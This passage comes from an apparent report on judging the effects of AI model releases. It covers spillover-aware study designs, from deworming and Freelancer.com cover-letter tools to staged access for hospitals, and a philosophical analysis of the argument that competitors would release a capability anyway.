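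A reanalysis by other researchers later challenged this part of the study. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, it found that a coding error had limited the original calculation to the 12 nearest schools. Correcting the error changed the estimates substantially, especially for schools 3 to 6 kilometers away, and the reanalysis found no statistically significant effect on worm infections in neighboring schools. In reply, Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya*, maintained that the reanalysis strongly supported the existence of spillovers. The dispute doesn't affect the finding that treated schools had lower infection rates, but the spillover estimates depend heavily on the distance over which researchers measure them.

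Economists have since used the same approach to study cash transfers. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied an experiment in rural Kenya that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households. They found that neighbors who received nothing also benefited, and that prices hardly rose.

### Prices and allocation rules

Researchers sometimes know exactly how people affect one another. In many school systems, for instance, an algorithm assigns children to schools using their families' preferences and a priority score. Each popular school has a cutoff, the lowest score that gets a child in, and families affect one another only by moving the cutoffs.

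In *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, Munro (2026) uses this structure to study what happens when low-income families in Chile learn which schools are good. A single informed family can apply to better schools and get in, but when all families are informed, more of them compete for the same places and admission cutoffs rise. Munro estimates which schools families would list if everyone were informed and if nobody were, then runs the assignment rules on both sets of applications.

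In an analysis that ignores spillovers, information raises low-income families' access to good schools by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. When admission cutoffs can move, the estimated gain from informing everyone is only 0.7 points. Informing a chosen subset of families raises access by 1 point, so the best policy for low-income families as a group is to leave some families uninformed.

This method can use data from a single market to estimate the effect of treating everyone, which neither of the previous designs can do. It needs a known allocation rule, and it assumes that a family's application doesn't depend on how many other families are informed. The assumption fails if informed parents tell their neighbors. The Chilean data record whether families said they knew about the information. The information wasn't assigned at random, so informed and uninformed families may differ in ways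 the data don't capture.

Without a known rule, researchers can learn less from a single experiment. Menzel (2025), in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, shows that they can still estimate average direct effects and spillovers between neighbors in a network, even when everyone's outcome depends on everyone else's. But those averages describe the experiment as it happened and might differ if different people had been treated. If treating half the population raises the price of bread for everyone, researchers can't detect that effect by comparing people within a single experiment, because it reaches them all equally.

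### Modeling the decisions

Economists can also build a model of how people make decisions, fit it to data, and simulate a policy nobody has tried. This structural approach is the usual answer to the Lucas critique. Heckman and colleagues used it to show that a $500 tuition subsidy would raise college attendance far less once wages adjusted.

Their model includes differences in learning ability, the choice between college and work, household saving, and employers who pay less for a skill as it becomes more common. It can therefore show effects on people whose choice the subsidy doesn't change. In a simulation of a much larger subsidy of $5,000, 2.5% of people switched to college and 0.3% switched away from it. Those who went to college either way gained about $420 over a lifetime, because the subsidy more than made up for their lower earnings and higher taxes. Those who never went earned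 more because their skills had become scarcer, but higher taxes roughly offset the gain.

Nobody can serve as a control group in that simulation. A researcher who used people with unchanged schooling to estimate the background trend in wages would mistake part of the subsidy's effect for the trend. But the partial estimate is right for one undecided student, because one more graduate doesn't change wages. The model puts that student's gain from college at about 30% of earnings whether or not wages can adjust.

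Economists can use structural models to answer questions they can't answer by experiment, but the answers depend on the models' assumptions. Heckman and colleagues varied several assumptions, including the tax schedule, and the general equilibrium effect stayed far below the partial equilibrium effect.

### An AI tool for cover letters

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post short jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. On April 19, 2023, it introduced a tool that writes a letter for a particular job with one click. Only workers with more expensive memberships could use it, and employers couldn't see who had access or which letters it had written. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in the months before and after the launch.

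They measured tailoring, or how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Before the launch, tailoring a letter took effort, so a tailored letter suggested to employers that the worker was interested and able. A worker whose letter was one standard deviation more tailored than average had about a 17% better chance of getting the job.

Cui and colleagues estimated the effect of access by comparing how outcomes changed over time for workers with and without the tool. Some of their results concern partial equilibrium and others general equilibrium.

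| Outcome | Change after the launch | Would a partial equilibrium study report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring by workers with access | Up 19% because of access | Yes |
| Chance of a callback for workers with access | Up 5.2% because of access | Yes |
| Link between tailoring and callbacks, all workers | Down 52% | No |
| Link between reputation and callbacks, all workers | Up 22% | No |
| Share of jobs that led to an interview or a hire | No visible change | No |
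| Average bids and average winning bids | No visible change | No |

Tailored letters were valuable because they took effort to write. Once anyone could produce one in seconds, employers paid less attention to them and more to workers' records on the site. Employers discounted tailoring by 70% in letters written with the tool and by 36% in letters written without it, so a worker who never used AI and still spent an hour on a letter got less for the effort. A partial equilibrium study would have missed this loss. It would have reported that the tool helps workers get more callbacks, meaning that employers contact them for a private conversation, and a reader might have concluded that every worker should have the tool.

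The 5.2% estimate is also fragile. It amounts to 0.38 percentage points on a callback rate of 7.37%, and it disappears if the two groups of workers were already on even slightly different trends. Better tailoring would explain only about 0.08 of the 0.38 points if employers rewarded it at the same rate as before the launch.

Part of the rest may be a spillover. Cui and colleagues argue that changes in the market probably affected both groups of workers similarly and would then cancel out of the comparison. But workers with access had better reputations, with an average score of 0.77 on the site, compared with 0.59 for the others. When employers began to rely more on reputation, workers with access would have gained even if they had never used the tool. A rough calculation from the published estimates puts this gain at about 0.23 points, more than half of the measured effect.

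The 52% figure has a different weakness. It compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no version of Freelancer.com without the AI tool as a control, so OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a month earlier could have contributed to the drop. Still, the drop came in the first month and persisted. It was also larger among employers who had hired on the site before (51%) than among those who hadn't (28.5%), which would fit with employers responding to a change in the letters.

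### Who gets hired

Totals can stay the same while different workers get the jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using a structural model of coding jobs on the same site. In the model, able workers find it easier to write a good application, so they put in more effort, and employers can partly infer ability from the result. Before AI, employers valued an application one standard deviation better than average as much as a $26 reduction in the worker's bid, and bids ranged from $30 to $250.

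Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before the spread of AI and then removed the written applications. In the simulated market, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall by 5%, because workers who can't show their ability have to compete on price. Able workers tend to have higher costs and lose that competition. The number of jobs filled falls by only 1.5%.

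These figures come from simulating a world in which letters are worthless, while Cui and colleagues observed a market in which letters had lost about half their value for callbacks. That may be why they saw no fall in wages. A drop in hiring as small as 1.5% would also be easy to miss in the data. The two studies differ more on whether employers have a good replacement for letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly replaced them. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, employers who turned to reputation were mostly choosing established workers over newcomers, with little gain in quality. Cui and colleagues found no visible change in how many jobs workers completed, which is some evidence that quality held up, though completion is a weak measure of quality.

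### Designs for AI releases

Freelancer.com gave its tool to some workers and not others, and developers of dangerous models often give access to only some organizations. Anthropic takes applications for its Mythos models, and OpenAI began GPT-6 Cyber with selected customers. If 300 qualified organizations apply and a developer can admit 100 a month, it could admit them in random order. The organizations still waiting would be a control group, like the Kenyan schools that started treatment later. Random ordering would not lengthen the average wait, although a developer may reasonably want to admit a power company before a small retailer.

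In a hypothetical example, hospitals use an AI model to find weaknesses in their own networks. By admitting hospitals in random order, the developer could measure how much access helps a hospital, but it could miss attackers who move to hospitals without access. To detect this shift, the developer could copy the French experiment and vary the share of hospitals admitted in each region.

| Share of a region's hospitals with access | Break-ins per 100 hospitals with access | Break-ins per 100 hospitals without access |
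|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| Half | 6 | 12 |
| All | 8 | – |

A researcher running an ordinary experiment in the middle row would conclude that the model halves break-ins, from 12 to 6. Giving the model to every hospital reduces them by only a fifth, from 10 to 8. Break-ins at hospitals without access rise from 10 to 12 because of displacement.

The design would work best for local defenses, such as fixing errors in how a hospital set up its own computers. If the model finds a flaw in software that all hospitals use, the patch protects the control group too, and the comparison understates the benefit. Criminal gangs that choose targets worldwide could also spread effects between regions. In these cases, a map of which organizations share software or suppliers would be more useful than a map of distances. Researchers could use it as Miguel and Kremer used the number of treated pupils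 nearby.

Randomizing defenders' access still wouldn't show what attackers do with a model, and no responsible developer would randomize access among criminals. Researchers therefore have to study attackers through natural experiments, in which something outside their control removes a tool. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban and of OxyContin's reformulation both worked this way. Hours-long outages of AI services could serve the same purpose, as could the US government's twenty-day removal of Anthropic's best models in June. If a type of fraud fell during those twenty days and rose again afterward, it probably depended on those models. If it didn't fall, the fraudsters had either found substitutes or never needed the models.

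The June withdrawal affected all of Anthropic's customers at once, so researchers would need to compare activities that relied heavily on its models with activities that didn't, much as the opioid studies compared states with high and low misuse. Researchers can also observe only quick responses during a gap of hours or days. New attackers may take months to enter a market, and people who have already learned a technique from a model can still use it after the model is withdrawn. Briefly removing a tool can therefore have a much smaller effect than releasing it did.

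Another option is to monitor the whole system. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which RAND posted in June, derives three indicators of AI risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. The comparison makes sense because a population's growth depends on other populations around it, as the number of fraudsters depends on how many people are easy to deceive. Such indicators might show that attackers were gaining on defenders. They wouldn't by themselves show which release was responsible, because that requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

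### Where the methods run out

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare harm requires a very large experiment. Suppose 10% of organizations suffer a break-in each year and access to a model lowers this to 8%. Researchers would need about 3,200 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rates were 1% and 0.8%, they would need about 35,000. Randomizing whole regions would raise both numbers. For an attack that happens once in a decade, no feasible number is enough, so assessors have to study something more common that they believe is related, such as failed attempts.

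Attackers also hide, so researchers have no list of fraudsters to follow. Crépon and colleagues, by contrast, knew which graduates had been offered assistance and could find out who had a job eight months later. Researchers could count frauds instead of fraudsters, as the opioid studies counted deaths, but they couldn't tell from the count how many involved AI.

A public release is harder to study than limited access because it reaches the whole world at once. If it convinces competitors that a capability is possible, or makes everyone warier of strangers on the phone, there is no unaffected group to compare with. This is Menzel's problem of influences that reach everyone equally, and a larger sample doesn't solve it. A structural model could in principle fill the gap, but Galdin and Silbert could build theirs because they had records of many ordinary hiring decisions. No such records exist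 for decisions to launch a pandemic or to race a rival to a new kind of AI.

Finally, the results arrive late. The Kenyan program began in 1998, and the main study came out in 2004. The November 2026 version of Cui and colleagues' paper is about a tool from April 2023. Anthropic, meanwhile, replaced Claude Fable 5.1 after about two months. A developer can shorten the wait by planning the comparison before launch, so that data collection on both groups starts on the first day. Even then, an estimate of how much one model helps will often be out of date when it appears. Estimates of how people respond may stay useful longer. Employers on Freelancer.com took less than a month to stop trusting a signal that AI had made easy to produce, and an assessor could start from that figure when estimating how quickly banks or their customers might stop trusting a familiar voice.

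## Whether a developer may rely on what others will do

Even a good estimate of how others will respond doesn't settle whether a developer may use it to justify a release. People have long defended doubtful work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Applied to AI, this replaceability argument has four steps:

1. Others will soon offer the same capability.
2. Withholding the model would therefore prevent little harm.
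3. Releasing it would bring benefits or help defenders.
4. Releasing it is therefore permissible, or even required.

### Whether others would get there anyway

The developer has to forecast what others will do if it holds back, written b(0) in the earlier formulas. A developer that has raced its competitors for years knows how they behave while it is racing, but that is weaker evidence of what they would do if it stopped. A competitor may offer the capability only because the developer's release proved it was possible.

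In reply, developers can point to discoveries that several teams made independently. One such discovery led to a dispute in December 2026 over AI research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps payments and private messages secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

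VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

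The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories", so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar ones. She does support caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article and add that "American labs are not the only research labs".

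The two companies' separate discoveries partly support Goldwasser's view. Both companies have some of the world's most advanced models, so the discoveries show that close rivals can make similar ones, but not how long a laboratory several months behind would take. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. If it did, China would have the capability partly because American companies had developed it, perhaps on the grounds that China would get it anyway.

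Goldwasser's defense of research doesn't automatically justify publishing the results or releasing a model that can reproduce them. Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and exact timelines. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Most of these precautions would be pointless if everyone else already had the same knowledge. The companies evidently think even a temporary delay is worthwhile.

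### What a temporary delay is worth

Suppose a model would enable 10 units of harm a month until defenders replace a weak system, which will take them eight months. A rival will release an equivalent model in five months. If the developer releases its model now, the harm is 80 units, but if it waits for the rival, the harm is 30, because attackers have the capability for only the last three months. Withholding the model therefore prevents more than half the harm, even though the forecast that others will soon offer the capability is correct.

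But a delay achieves much less if defenders don't start work until a model is public. In the example, they would finish eight months after the rival's release, and the same 80 units of harm would come later. A developer that withholds a model therefore has to persuade defenders to use the time. In the cryptography case, the government and both companies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect these standards, and they now plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

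In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this transition made it an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless AI undermines all the hard problems cryptography relies on. Designers can still change a standard while few people use it. That month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried less risk than publishing the December findings would have.

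The claim that withholding prevents "little" harm can also mislead. In his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", the philosopher Jonathan Glover points out that a harm may look small only because the whole problem is so large. Twenty additional frauds are a tiny share of all fraud, but they still have victims.

Glover also imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, the bandits ease their consciences by each taking one bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a fraction of the harm rather than none. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model makes everybody's email very slightly less trustworthy should count its share of the total loss of trust. This reasoning doesn't address the objection that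 if the developer held back, a competitor would do the same harm.

### Benefits that others would also provide

If competitors will soon offer the same capability, they will also offer many of the same benefits. Suppose a model would cause 100 units of harm and 120 of benefit if nobody else had a similar one, and competitors will produce 90% of both anyway. The release then adds 10 units of harm and 12 of benefit, for a net gain of 2. A developer that compared the 10 with the full 120 would overstate the gain as 110.

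Developers can reply that benefits and harms aren't equally replaceable. A hospital may be unable to run an open-weight model safely, or may not trust a foreign supplier, while a criminal has no such concerns. Timing can also matter. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If that is right, defenders may gain far more from a tool now than from an equivalent next year. But the timing argument supports giving defenders access first much more strongly than it supports giving the tool to defenders and attackers on the same day.

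### George and the weapons laboratory

If a developer has good evidence that others will offer a capability, that withholding it would prevent almost no harm, and that releasing it would do some good, does it follow that the developer may release it? In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) describes George, a young chemist who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

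A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good or harm results, would say that George should obviously take the job. Bernard Williams doubts that this is obvious. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls "negative responsibility". This view leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George would lose his integrity if he treated his opposition to weapons as just another unpleasant feeling to add to the total.

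In Bernard Williams's example, George is a chemist offered a job in weapons research that someone more zealous would otherwise take. He has a better excuse than most AI developers. He would slow the research by taking the job, whereas a developer that releases a model usually speeds up its use. The comparison fits better when a company says it builds advanced AI because less careful people would otherwise lead the field.

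Glover disagrees with Bernard Williams and thinks consequences should decide. Someone who refuses to take part in a wrong, knowing that others will suffer more as a result, may be putting their own moral purity ahead of those people's welfare. But Glover doesn't readily accept the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. There will always be somebody willing to work as a hired killer, so that excuse could defend almost any crime. He therefore also counts the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can do something useful instead, may make the work less respectable among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects grow as people copy one another, which Glover calls a spiral. He compares it to a run on a currency, in which each sale weakens confidence and leads to more sales.

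For an unknown scientist, such effects may be too small to outweigh a family's need for income. Glover notes that a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. Bernard Williams likewise sets aside the danger that George will set a precedent, because George's position isn't public enough. A leading AI developer is far more visible than George, and its competitors study what it does. If it releases a dangerous model because it has excellent monitoring, a rival with poor monitoring may cite the release as a precedent, even though the justification doesn't apply to the rival.

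### Harms that several parties cause together

In some cases, relying on what others will do is clearly right. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them, and you are one of five available. If you could save ten other people elsewhere, you should go, because the remaining four will save the miners without you. If you stayed and claimed a fifth of the credit, the ten would die and no additional miners would be saved.

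Parfit then describes two people, X and Y, who each shoot the same victim. Either shot would have been fatal, so each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If we looked only at the difference each made, we would conclude that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself.

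Two developers that release equally dangerous models on the same day are in the same position as X and Y. If both had held back, there would have been no harm. The case is harder if a third developer will release a similar model whatever the first two do. The first two then could not prevent the harm even by acting together, though all three could. A developer can still ask whether it would be part of the group that causes the harm, but holding back may not help anyone.

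Some courts have dealt with a similar problem. In the GovAI policy brief on competitors' models, Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines over a career. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer, so at least four of the five companies would have had to protect the worker to prevent the disease. Each company could therefore argue that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and by that test no company would be liable. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the test in such cases and hold every company liable.

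Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example through fake sexual images. A company that weakened its safeguards because a competitor had none would be especially vulnerable to such claims, since it could hardly say that the harm was unforeseeable. They do not offer a full legal analysis, and the parallel is limited because all five mining companies exposed the worker, whereas a developer whose model the offender never used contributed nothing to the injury, even if its model could have produced the same picture.

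### Who makes the forecast

A developer has to predict what others will do, whereas judges and philosophers can stipulate it. The developer also usually profits from one of the possible answers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, both companies were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

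A moderate bias can reverse the decision. Suppose a release adds 100 units of harm if nobody else offers the capability, 5 if somebody does, and 15 units of benefit in both cases. If p is the probability that somebody else will offer it, the expected harm is 100 − 95p, so the release is worthwhile only if p is above about 89%. At an honest estimate of 80%, the expected harm is 24 units, which exceeds the benefit. A developer that persuades itself that p is 95% expects less than 10 units of harm and releases the capability.

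Outsiders often can't check the estimate. In the cryptography case, Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them completely. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents other cryptographers from judging how soon a foreign laboratory might find the same weaknesses. Glover accepted that people might sometimes have to act in secret on reasoning from what others will do. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, explains that if everyone accepted such reasoning openly, people would use bad versions of it to rationalize terrible behavior. Secrecy doesn't solve this problem for a company, because the public bears the risk and has good reason to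 ask for the calculation.

The forecast can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers face the figures above, and each is 95% sure that the other will release. Both release, so both forecasts are correct. The first release adds 100 units of harm and the second adds 5, against 30 units of benefit. If each had been confident that the other would hold back, both would have held back, and those forecasts would also have been correct. A forecast's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it justified the decision.

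Developers should still consider reactions, because ignoring them can also do harm. In the fraud example, a developer that looked only at its own model would count 20 additional frauds a month and might withhold it, even though releasing it would prevent 13.7 a month once the banks responded. If the banks had no other way to improve their defenses, withholding the model would leave customers worse off. A developer could make this mistake in good faith and never learn of it, since nobody reports the frauds that a withheld model would have prevented.

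### Rules that combine both kinds of reasoning

A developer could set a fixed limit on the risk from its own model, regardless of what competitors did. Below that limit, an outside party would forecast how others would react, and the developer would release the model only if total harm was not expected to rise. The table compares this combined rule with two simpler ones, using invented units of expected harm. A developer that looks only at its own model's risk releases any model with a risk of up to 10 units. The combined rule has a limit of 50.

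| Model | Own risk | Developer's forecast of the change in total harm | Outside forecast | Own risk only | Developer's forecast only | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds software flaws | 30 | −10 | −5 | Withhold | Release | Release |
| Imitates voices | 30 | −2 | +8 | Withhold | Release | Withhold |
| Designs viruses | 500 | −1 | −1 | Withhold | Release | Withhold |

In the bottom row, both forecasters expect a release to reduce harm slightly, but the combined rule still forbids it. If they are right, following the rule results in 1 more unit of harm than releasing would. If they are wrong and the full danger materializes, a release adds 500 units, so they would have to be at least 99.8% sure for a release to reduce expected harm. Nobody can forecast competitors and attackers that reliably. Glover might object that the developer is avoiding its own part in the harm while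 other people suffer more of it. But the limit can be justified by its consequences, because it protects against errors that forecasters can't rule out. It also prevents a competitor's weak safeguards from lowering the standard.

Outside forecasters have their own interests. A government agency may know more than a developer about foreign laboratories. VandeHei reports that the NSA already scrutinizes unreleased models, and occasionally slows them, more than the public knows. He regards the government's handling of the encryption problem as "smart, proactive thinking". But an agency that breaks codes may want to keep some weaknesses secret, and the public can't check a secret review any better than a company's. Independent research groups, which have less to gain, also have less access.

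Publishing predictions before a release would help with both problems. A forecaster might state the probability that a competitor will match the model within six months, how many flaws defenders will have patched by then, and how many attacks will have used the model. Anyone could score the predictions later. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If no competitor matches the model in time, a forecaster who said 95% scores 0.90 and one who said 60% scores 0.36. If publishing a prediction would help attackers or encourage rivals, the forecaster could publish a digital fingerprint of the text and reveal the text later, so that anyone could check it had not changed.

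To catch self-fulfilling forecasts, the forecaster should give two probabilities: one for what competitors will do if the developer releases the model, and one for what they will do if it doesn't. Each release decision lets the forecaster check only one of them, so evidence about the second has to come from models that developers withhold, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but results accumulate quickly. If 13 developers each release three models a year, and a forecaster gives a 90% chance each time that a competitor will catch up within six months, the forecaster should be right about 35 times out of 39. If competitors catch up only 23 times, the forecaster has been making releases look safer than they were.
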